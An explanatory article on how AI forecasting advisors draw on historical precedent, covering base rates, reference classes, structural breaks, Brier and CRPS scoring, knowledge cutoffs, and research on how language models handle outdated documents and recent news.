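# AI Advisors and Historical Precedent in Unprecedented Situations

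## What it means to advise from precedent

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts, analyses or recommendations an organization uses to make decisions. A minister's staff might ask one whether a ceasefire will hold, or a manager might ask whether a supplier will still be solvent next year. Like a human expert, the system has little to go on except precedent, meaning past cases that serve as a guide to the present one. It can draw on how often something happened, which way it was heading, or how closely an old case resembles the new one.

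Precedent works well most of the time, because most years resemble the year before. But when a situation has no close parallel in the record, such as the collapse of a long-lived regime or the arrival of a novel threat, advice based on precedent may lead an institution to act as if past patterns still held. People also often make the opposite mistake of calling a situation unprecedented when the record would have served them well, and an AI advisor can do the same.

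### The advisors

The most familiar AI advisor is a general-purpose language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text and answers questions in prose. Capgemini (2026), a consultancy with an interest in the AI market, surveyed 500 top executives, and more than half said they already use AI to support or inform strategic decisions. Most of them use it for research, analysis and summaries. Diplomats use it in much the same way. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the US government fund that paid for the project, reports that the department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees, who save time on research and drafting.

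*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) gives an example of a leader asking a general-purpose chatbot to predict the response to an unusual event. It quotes a *Time* report that in December 2025 President Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to one unnamed official, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, crowds celebrated, and Trump was reportedly impressed. The story does not establish that the answer influenced the decision, and one good guess is weak evidence of reliability.

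Other AI advisors give numerical answers. In February 2026, the think tank RAND completed Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which estimates the probability of events such as regime change. *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026) proposes a more elaborate system for geopolitical questions, in which software selects the most suitable of many specialized AI agents (regional, economic, religious, historical and so on) and combines their outputs into one forecast with uncertainty estimates. This design has no test results so far.

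Some statistical models learn from one kind of record and answer one kind of question. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, predicts every month how many people will die in conflicts involving states, up to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* page. *About GCRI*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an index that covers 140 countries over four years and multiplies the probability of violent conflict by its likely intensity. Such a model can't answer questions about a banking crisis, but its users know fairly exactly which historical records it learned from, which is rarely true of a language model.

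### A question for a foreign ministry

Suppose a foreign ministry asks its AI advisor how likely a neighbouring government is to fall within twelve months. The same party has ruled the neighbour for thirty years. "Fall" means that the party loses control of the state, by any route. The ministry needs the estimate to decide whether to pay for an evacuation plan and whether to sign a long-term gas contract.

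Suppose also that governments of this sort have fallen in 2 out of every 100 country-years on record (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Suppose too that the neighbour's foreign patron withdrew its troops this spring and the army's pay is now late. An advisor that gave the withdrawal and the late pay a lot of weight might answer 30 percent instead of 2 percent. All of these figures are invented.

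The invented ministry's question is realistic. For The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), RAND ran its system on Iran and got a 20 percent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, higher than many experts would have given. The article also reports that the Dutch foreign ministry uses a conflict model named CAST and that the EU's diplomatic service uses the Oslo system. One user it quotes, Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, considers three public models useful once strife is under way but unreliable on the onset of a new conflict, which is what the invented ministry is asking about.

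### Base rates and the two views

The 2 percent in the example is a base rate, the share of past cases of a given kind in which the outcome occurred. The set of cases used to calculate it, here the country-years of long-ruling governments, is the reference class. A different class would give a different base rate, and choosing between classes can be hard.

Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand, such as the troops, the late pay and the mood of the generals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a story about a textbook he was writing with colleagues, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces from an interview. Everyone in the group, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert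 how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven years or more. He had known this all along, but it had not affected his own guess.

That case favours the outside view, and so do the small experiments cited in the LessWrong forum's entry on it. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they recalled finishing those one day before the deadline too. The entry adds that people disagree about how far this lesson extends. A government that has just lost its foreign patron may resemble the governments in its reference class much less than a student's new essay resembles last year's.

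### Three kinds of novelty

"Unprecedented" covers at least three different situations, and they cause different trouble for an advisor.

In the mildest, a known process produces a value beyond the recorded range. A river floods higher than in a century of measurements, though rain and soil behave as they always have. In the ministry's case, the neighbour might see the largest protests in its history, with the same grievances and police tactics as before. The record still helps because the relations the advisor learned between causes and effects still hold, though extrapolating from it is risky.

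Sometimes the process itself changes. A lasting change is called a structural break, after which relations estimated from earlier data no longer hold. If the neighbour's government survived for thirty years because foreign troops protected it, that record is weak evidence of its chances without them. Naik (2026), in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*, quotes Krishan Sharma, who manages model risk at Citi, on why traditional models often stop working after a blockade or new sanctions. Such an event "changes the distribution entirely", rather than being an unusually large move within the familiar one.

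Sometimes the outcome is one that nobody listed. An advisor might split its probability among a coup, an uprising and a lost election, and then the country's parliament and another country's vote to merge the two. Data cannot help the advisor estimate the probability of an option that the question leaves out. Whether an outcome counts as unlisted depends on who made the list. An analyst who had considered only coups, uprisings and elections in Venezuela would have missed the possibility of foreign forces seizing the president, which the White House had been discussing.

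An event can also be shocking without being new in any of these senses. The risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft built a war-forecasting model on data from 1995 to 2022, so the model had no data on the war that began in Iran on February 28, 2026. The company told Naik that in early January the model would still have shown a 66 percent probability of that war. That figure deserves somewhat less weight because the company tested its own model after the fact. If it is roughly right, the conditions that preceded older wars were visible in Iran too, and the old record was still informative.

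### Back to the average, or on with the trend

"Relying on the past" is also ambiguous. It can mean returning to the long-run frequency or extrapolating the recent trend in a series.

Two forecasters can both reason from precedent and make very different predictions. Suppose the neighbouring country has averaged 10 large protests a month for thirty years, but the last four months brought 10, 20, 30 and 40. A forecaster who expects a return to the average predicts 10 for next month, while one who extends the trend predicts 50.

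- If the unrest burns out and the count drops back to 10, the average was right and the trend was far too high.
- If the count settles at a new level of 40, the average is too low by 30 and the trend too high by 10.
- If the count keeps climbing to 50, the trend was right and the average was far too low.

The two habits tend to err in opposite directions. Forecasting from the average can miss a change, while forecasting from the trend can carry it too far. They can also fail together, as at 80 protests, where both forecasts are too low. No one can draw a prediction from the claim that AI advisors are biased toward the past without knowing which habit it refers to. Katayoun Kishi, chief data scientist at the group that runs CAST, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether last month or the last thirty years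 should count for more.

### Two errors

An advisor can keep to precedent after precedent has failed, or drop it while it still holds.

Marine insurance is a simple example of the first error. Before the Iran war, cover against war risk in the Strait of Hormuz cost a small fraction of a percent of a ship's value per voyage. Shortly after the war began, Lloyd's of London was quoting as much as 1 percent, according to Naik. An underwriter who kept charging the old rate because of the many quiet years before the war would have charged too little, since the strait had become more dangerous.

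The same war may also illustrate the second error. On the day it began, bets on the prediction market Polymarket implied a 55 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse by the end of 2027. By June 8 the figure had fallen to 13 percent, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). The regime was still in power in December, when Bremmer (2026) examined how it had lasted in *How is Iran's regime still in power?* Bettors seem to have reacted to the bombing and too quickly discounted the durability of established regimes. That reading could be wrong, because the deadline is still a year away and an event with a 55 percent chance fails to happen 45 percent of the time.

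An advisor that never departs from the historical record will miss every break from it, while one that treats every alarming headline as a break will announce many collapses that never come. No fixed attitude avoids both errors, so the practical question is how often an advisor makes each one and how much harm each does.

### Keeping score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good, so forecasters look at many. They first check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated advisor gives events a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent of them happen. Calibration takes longer to check for rare events. If an advisor correctly gives each of 50 unrelated governments a 2 percent chance of falling in a given year, one should fall per year on average, but there is a 36 percent chance that none will fall in a given year.

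Calibration is also not enough, because an advisor that always repeats the base rate can be well calibrated without helping its users tell which government is in danger. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish between cases. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. If the ministry's advisor states a 2 percent chance that the government will fall, the score is (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 if it survives and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 if it falls. A forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.09 and 0.49, respectively.

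The averages over many such cases show how the score treats the two errors:

| Advisor's answer | Average score if the true chance is 2% | Average score if the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.288 |
| 30% | 0.098 | 0.210 |

The honest answer scores best in each column, and the wrong one scores 0.078 worse in either case. The Brier score therefore penalizes relying on a precedent that no longer applies as much as abandoning one that still does. A ministry might weigh these errors differently, because an unneeded evacuation plan costs money, while the lack of a needed one could lead to deaths.

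Researchers often use the base rate as the forecast to beat. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to design small research experiments and to forecast an event in each. The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a simple base rate taken from other experiments (lower is better). GPT-6 Astra and three other models overestimated how often their events would occur, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. Research experiments are very different from the fall of a government, but the result counts against the claim that all AI forecasters are overconfident.

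For quantities there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to a forecast of a whole range of values. Suppose the advisor forecasts how many of the neighbour's provinces will declare an emergency, and gives 50 percent to none, 30 percent to one and 20 percent to two. This amounts to a series of yes-or-no forecasts: a 50 percent chance that the number is at most zero, 80 percent that it is at most one, and 100 percent that it is at most two. If two provinces declare an emergency, the first two statements turn out false and the third true. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores: 0.5² + 0.8² + 0² = 0.89. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a price, an integral replaces the sum:

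CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, y is the value that occurs, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

The two scores diverge when the result lies outside the range of outcomes the advisor considered. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but if ten provinces declare an emergency instead of two, the CRPS rises from 0.89 to 8.89, and each further province adds 1.

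## How the historical record enters an AI advisor's answer

How the foreign ministry's advisor arrives at 2 percent or 30 percent depends on what kind of system it is. A statistical model such as the Oslo system bases its estimate on a table of past conflicts that its makers chose. A language model draws on its training text, which ends at some date. It may also look up documents or follow instructions about how to reason, and its developer may have trained it further on old forecasting questions. All of these bring the past into its answer, and they sometimes conflict.

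### Frequencies absorbed in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in building a language model. The program predicts each next word in a very large collection of text, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. The probabilities it learns depend on what people write, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

Suppose each fall of a government prompts 50 articles and each quiet year only one. With 2 falls in 100 country-years, 100 articles describe a fall and 98 describe a quiet year, so a reader who counted articles would put the yearly risk at about 50% instead of 2%. A language model does more than count articles, and its training text probably includes books that state the real rate. But the frequencies it learns may not favour stability.

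The evidence is mixed on whether language models favor change or the status quo. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one set of experiments in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting biases of language models and those of people before ChatGPT existed (1 would be a perfect match). It suggests that the models learned human biases, including the neglect of base rates, from the same information. That is plausible, although some questions may mislead anyone who tries them. If this explanation is right, models learn both the historical record and the habit of ignoring it during pretraining.

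The probability of a sentence can also differ greatly from the probability of the event it describes. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. In the hardest pairs, the possible event was odd and the impossible one contained a word that suited the topic. The models often rated "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" above the same sentence ending in "the explorer", although an explorer could conceivably write a ticket and a brake could not. No model did better than chance on these pairs, and some did worse. Size didn't help, since no model rose above chance in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

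This finding is limited because the researchers used base models, which continue text and have had no training in answering questions. They also tested only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living being can do, and the models did much better when the possible event was typical. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that the internal representations of language models separate such categories better than their output probabilities do, so an advisor that reasons at length may do better than the raw probabilities suggest. It may still overestimate the likelihood of an event because the description is familiar. "The unpaid army staged a coup" is a more familiar sort of sentence than "parliament voted to merge the country with its neighbour", and that difference could skew the ministry's estimate for reasons unrelated to either danger.

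### Judging a conflict by its country

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested what two language models had learned in training about conflict in 22 countries. Each question gave the models only a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. Violence escalated in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from the most recent 40 percent of months. English-language coverage of these countries is very uneven. Between 2020 and early 2026, Myanmar got 0.29 articles per conflict event, while Israel got 63.9.

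GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered yes in all 210 cases from seven thinly covered countries, where 53 escalations occurred.

Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) and recall (the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted):

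F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to eleven measures of recent violence, without including the country as an input. In a second round, the language models also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

| Forecaster | F1 on all 660 cases | F1 with event counts added |
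|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without country names | 0.402 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Answering yes every time | 0.333 | not tested |

Nemkova concludes that language models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them. The first round gives limited support for this because the regression received recent death counts, which the question was about, while the language models received only a name and a date. Without news about a particular month, it is natural to give the same answer every month. GPT-4o's constant no was also right in 115 of 120 cases, so it may have reflected a sensible low probability that the yes-or-no format turned into a no. Llama's constant yes is harder to justify, because it was wrong in 157 of 210 cases. Llama also erred in the opposite direction, so only GPT-4o's errors look like a bias toward calm.

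In the second round, event counts made both models worse overall, a more worrying result for an organization that hopes to fix a weak model by giving it data. The counts helped mainly where the earlier answers had been useless. In the heavily covered countries, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations, up from none. Nemkova acknowledges that death counts or a different presentation might have worked better.

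Both models are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what an organization would get today. A newer test, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), gives models 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the outputs of two conventional statistical models, then tests their predictions for the following two weeks. It has 310 cases from five countries and another 300 from twelve more. Because every case includes so much evidence, the test can't show whether newer models still judge by country when they have little other information.

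### The knowledge cutoff

Pretraining text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. If the ministry's advisor had a cutoff of last winter and could not look anything up, it would answer as though the foreign patron's troops were still in the country.

A model can't reliably report its own knowledge cutoff. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) builds its forecasting model on Qwen3, an open model that Alibaba released in April 2025. When asked for its cutoff, Qwen3 gave inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024, and it frequently treated events of 2024 as still to come. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) similarly reports that Google's Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, despite a documented cutoff of June 2025.

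Chatbots' answers about the capture of Nicolás Maduro showed how this can mislead a user. On the morning of January 3, 2026, hours after the raid, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies at length. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," said Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

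The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had training data that ended in September 2024. Its prior (what it had absorbed before the conversation) overrode a true report in the user's question. Without search, ChatGPT had grounds to say that Maduro was president in September 2024, but not that nothing had happened since. Retrieval corrected the error. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on January 5, after searching the web.

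Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, takes the episode as proof that they are stuck in the past. CJR blames erratic decisions about when to search, which is probably the immediate cause, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. But the two explanations may be connected. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have spent less computing effort on it. If systems check implausible-sounding questions least, they will do worst on the events that depart most from the record.

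WIRED asked about something that had already happened, so ChatGPT's denial was not a failed forecast. An advisor that had put the chance of a capture at 5 percent the day before might have been perfectly calibrated. Nor does the denial show how well ChatGPT would have predicted the aftermath once it had the news. Grok did make a forecast about the aftermath when it guessed that many Venezuelans would celebrate.

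### Retrieved documents

Most AI advisors can now search for information. The software adds the passages a search returns to the prompt, and the model draws on them to write its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model information about events after its training cutoff, but it also brings in older writing. For example, most of what analysts have written about a thirty-year-old government that has lost its patron dates from before the loss. A search may even return a prediction market's price, which the model can simply copy.

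In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured the harm an outdated document can do to a model's answers. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, where an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers counted a failure only when a model answered correctly on its own and then answered incorrectly after seeing one genuine but outdated document.

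This happened to 30 percent of Llama's correct answers and 37 percent of Qwen's, even without an instruction to trust the document. Telling the models to follow it raised the rates to 66 and 75 percent. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, so a stronger model is not necessarily safer. When the document was current, the open models followed it at least 97 percent of the time, so they seem to follow whatever document they receive.

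Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 cases in which a rule had changed. They showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the change and one after, and the models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt stated when the old rule had lapsed, one large model switched correctly in all 50 cases and another in 47.

That result is encouraging for legal and medical advice, where someone can look up the date a rule ended. It helps the ministry less, because there is no official record of whether thirty years of analysis stopped applying when the last foreign soldier left. The ministry is trying to find out whether the old relations still hold.

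### When the latest news counts for too much

Recent documents can also lead a model away from a correct forecast based on the historical record. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 prediction-market questions, with and without up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, a model correctly said no, reasoning that the index tends to fall back from such levels and that few trading days remained. After reading snippets about record highs, it said yes. Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. A model first relied on precedent and correctly said no, then switched to yes after reading headlines about a likely rise.

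Overall, the effect of news was more mixed. Averaged over the four models, accuracy with news rose from 47 to 59 percent on finance, but fell from 68 to 58 percent on technology and from 63 to 49 percent on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a few answers could account for much of these changes. GPT-5, the newest of the four, lost no accuracy in any of the six subjects when it received news, and its Brier score improved in five. Recency errors may therefore be becoming less common as models improve, although one model tested on 150 questions is weak evidence.

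*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found a similar weakness in small models that received a whole sequence of news items. The models revised their forecasts in response to minor fluctuations, while human forecasters kept theirs steady. Giving the models the full sequence did not consistently improve their forecasts compared with giving them only the latest item.

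A surprising result can have the same effect as a headline. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked people and a language model to judge athletes from short descriptions of their results. When a fast runner lost once to a slower one, the model sometimes rated the two as equal or the slower runner as faster, although the other results indicated otherwise. People adjusted their judgments more moderately.

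How much should one loss matter? Suppose earlier races make it 90 percent likely that Ana is faster than Bea, and suppose the slower of the two wins one race in five. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more probable the new result is on one view than on the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if Ana is faster ÷ probability if Bea is faster)

The odds that Ana is faster start at 9 to 1. Bea's win has a probability of 0.2 if Ana is faster and 0.8 if Bea is, so her win lowers the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. Wong and colleagues call their analysis tentative, and they based it on reading the answers of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B.

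A tidier test comes from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They showed models 40 values of a series and asked for the next ones. Each value followed the rule

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

where μ is a constant and ρ measures persistence, meaning how much of today's level carries over. If protests follow this rule with μ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, their long-run average is 10 a month. After a month with 40 protests, the best forecast is 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25, halfway back to the average. A forecaster who kept the same average but took ρ to be 0.9 would predict 37. The smaller models made this kind of mistake, as people do, while the larger ones judged persistence about right. These models are old too, and the rule never changed during the experiment, so it can't show how they would handle a structural break.

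By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given sources stayed more cautious than prediction markets and rarely gave extreme probabilities, even when the market was nearly certain. But the comparison covered only outcomes that occurred, for which a higher forecast always looks better in hindsight.

### Instructions to start from a base rate

One simple way to try to correct both kinds of error is to tell the advisor to start with the historical record and then adjust. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this among 37 variations on a plain request for a forecast, using four models and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt told the model to start with "the historical frequency of similar events" and adjust for the details of the case. Another asked in how many of 100 similar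 cases the event would occur.

Both did slightly better than the plain request. In the main analysis, where Brier scores were a little over 0.2, the first improved the score by 0.011 and the second by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant there, though both were in a simpler test. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, which is formally the same procedure, worsened the score by 0.030. It also pushed forecasts further from 50 percent, so overconfidence is a likely reason.

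The team then combined the better prompts and added two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. No combination robustly improved the forecasts. One prompt written by superforecasters, people selected for their sustained accuracy in forecasting tournaments, made the forecasts significantly worse.

The weak results make sense, because such an instruction contains no data. The model still has to produce the historical frequency from the same training text, and the average forecast moved only from 45 to 43 percent. Adjusting that frequency to the case at hand is even harder. To get from a base rate of 2 percent to an answer of 30 percent, the ministry's advisor must move the odds from 2:98 to 30:70, a factor of 21. That change is justified only if a departing patron and a late payroll are 21 times as common before a fall as in other years. This may be true, but the prompt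 can't establish it.

This experiment also doesn't show what base-rate instructions do when precedent fails, because few of its questions involved a change in the process behind the data. The questions included whether it would be warmer at a French weather station a week later and whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024.

### Further training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a finished model on questions whose answers have since become known. They give the model only information from before the outcome, and it makes several attempts at the question (four in *Future-as-Label*, 2026), each ending in a probability. A scoring rule then grades every attempt against the outcome, and training makes the reasoning in the better-than-average attempts more likely.

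Suppose a model answers the same question four times, giving the neighbour's government a 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent chance of falling, and the government survives. The Brier scores are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.116. Training then favours the three lower answers and discourages the 60 percent answer. If the government had fallen, the average would have been about 0.59, and training would have favoured the 30 and 60 percent answers. Over many questions, a model scores best by stating probabilities that match the frequencies in its training set, given the evidence in each case.

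This seems to work better than changing the prompt. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model in this way on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket and let it search for its own evidence. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 questions, the model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256, at about 5 percent of the cost. The 0.002 gap is too small to show which model is better, but the small model clearly gained from the training if it can match a much larger one.

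The weakness is that the training questions come from a short period of history. For a comparison model, *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 questions written from the articles of five news outlets, all with resolution dates between August 2025 and February 2026. Many of these questions must reflect the same wars, elections and markets. If few long-lived governments fell in those seven months, training would have rewarded giving such governments a low probability of falling, even when their patrons had left. Adding more questions from the same months would not correct that.

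## Reference classes: how they are chosen and when to depart from them

Any base rate an AI advisor uses depends on which past cases were counted. Most research on choosing those cases concerns human forecasters, but AI advisors face the same difficulty because it comes from the evidence rather than the forecaster.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a method for taking the outside view in 1979, after finding that planners tend to neglect it. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), blamed "a strong tendency to consider problems as unique". The remedy is reference class forecasting, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), breaks into three steps:

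1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The planner's own guess can still count for something in the third step. In its simplest form, Kahneman and Tversky's correction is

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

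where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well guesses of this kind have tracked results. Suppose a team expects to finish a textbook in 2 years, similar teams took 8 on average, and r is only 0.2. The corrected forecast is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8) = 6.8 years. A team whose guesses had always proved right could set r to 1 and ignore the class.

Kahneman's textbook team took eight years to finish its book, about as long as its curriculum expert's memory of other teams implied. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke rather than evidence for the method, and makes the more modest claim that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

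The better evidence comes from transport, where Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Over 70 years, the forecasts stayed too low on average and did not become more accurate. Errors caused by poor data or crude models should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, so Flyvbjerg instead attributes the overruns to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding. A reference class avoids both problems because nobody has to predict how well the particular project will go.

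Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment with new college students, who expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20 percent lower. Merely recalling the comparison reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Half of the past rail projects had overrun by 40 percent or less, and four in five by 57 percent or less, so a planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget adds 57 percent to the estimate. The first recorded use was a review of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The reviewers put the cost at £357 million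 for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Edinburgh eventually opened one shortened line in 2014, made from parts of two planned lines, for £776 million. Because this was not the line they had reviewed, its cost can't directly test the £400 million figure, but it gives little reason to think their estimates were too high.

Flyvbjerg argues that the method helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them, such as a city's first tram, because planners are most optimistic about such projects and other cities have records. He concedes that it may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology. The ministry's case resembles the tram, since the fall of the neighbour's government would be the first in that country for decades, but governments have fallen many times elsewhere.

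### One case, many classes

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn described the main difficulty in choosing a reference class. Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite answers to whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. One case belongs to many classes with different rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

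The ministry has the same trouble. Suppose the neighbour became independent fifty years ago, and the present party took over thirty years ago by merging with the founding party, which the ministry's analysts don't count as a fall. The country then has no falls in 50 years. Reading that as a risk of zero would be absurd, so the analysts use Laplace's rule of succession. After s events in n trials, it sets the chance of an event in the next trial at

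(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace derived this by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely before the first trial. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a fall and one without. For the neighbour it gives 1/52, or about 2 percent. Other classes give other answers, and all the figures here are invented:

| Reference class | Record | Chance of a fall within a year |
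|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's own history | no fall in 50 years | about 2% |
| Governments in the region | 12 falls in 400 country-years | 3% |
| Aged rulers who lost the army's support | 6 of 20 fell within a year | 30% |

The gap between the last two rows is too large for small samples to explain. If the cases are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 5 percent for the region and about 15 to 52 percent for the aged rulers. None of the rows is wrong, but the first and last rest on assumptions that may not hold. The first uses Laplace's rule, which assumes that the risk is the same every year, and the departure of the foreign troops may have changed it. The last assumes that this ruler has lost the army's support, but the ministry knows only that the soldiers' pay is late.

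Even the first row depends on when the analyst starts counting. Counting from when the present party took power would give 30 quiet years instead of 50, and a risk of 1/32, or about 3 percent.

In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rules out the widest classes but doesn't specify how much data makes a statistic reliable. Adding "whose foreign patron has just left" to the third row might leave two cases, and adding the region might leave none. Enough narrowing always produces a class that contains only the neighbour.

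Classes can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose the region's 400 country-years include four in which an aged ruler had lost the army, but nobody recorded how those four turned out. The regional total of 12 falls is consistent with all four rulers falling or none. The usual reading of Reichenbach is that no conclusion follows in such a case, though the ministry still has to decide about the evacuation plan. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible.

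Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that an advisor can't escape the problem by giving a degree of belief instead of a frequency, because every leading account of probability faces some version of it. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, meaning that they hold relative to some stated information. On that view, an estimate of "2 percent" is incomplete until the advisor adds "given only that there has been no fall in 50 years," which also makes clear that the estimate ignores the troops.

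### Weighing cases by similarity

A reference class has a hard edge, since each past case is either in or out. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an alternative in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), in which every remembered case counts in proportion to its similarity to the present one. The value of an action a in the present problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum covers the remembered cases in which someone took that action in an earlier problem q and got a result r. The term s(p, q) measures how similar the two problems are, and u(r) measures how good the result was, with zero as the level that would just satisfy the decision maker.

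Suppose the ministry remembers two earlier gas contracts with shaky governments. One has a similarity of 0.8 and went well (+10), and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and went badly (−20). Signing then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −2. The ministry also remembers one case in which it waited, which has a similarity of 0.5 and went mildly well (+4). Waiting scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it is the better choice.

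If the troops' departure makes all the old cases a hundred times less similar to the present, the scores shrink to −0.02 and 0.02. Waiting still ranks first, but both options now score almost the same as an untried action, which scores 0 because it has no cases. The near-tie accurately reflects how little the ministry can learn from its past cases.

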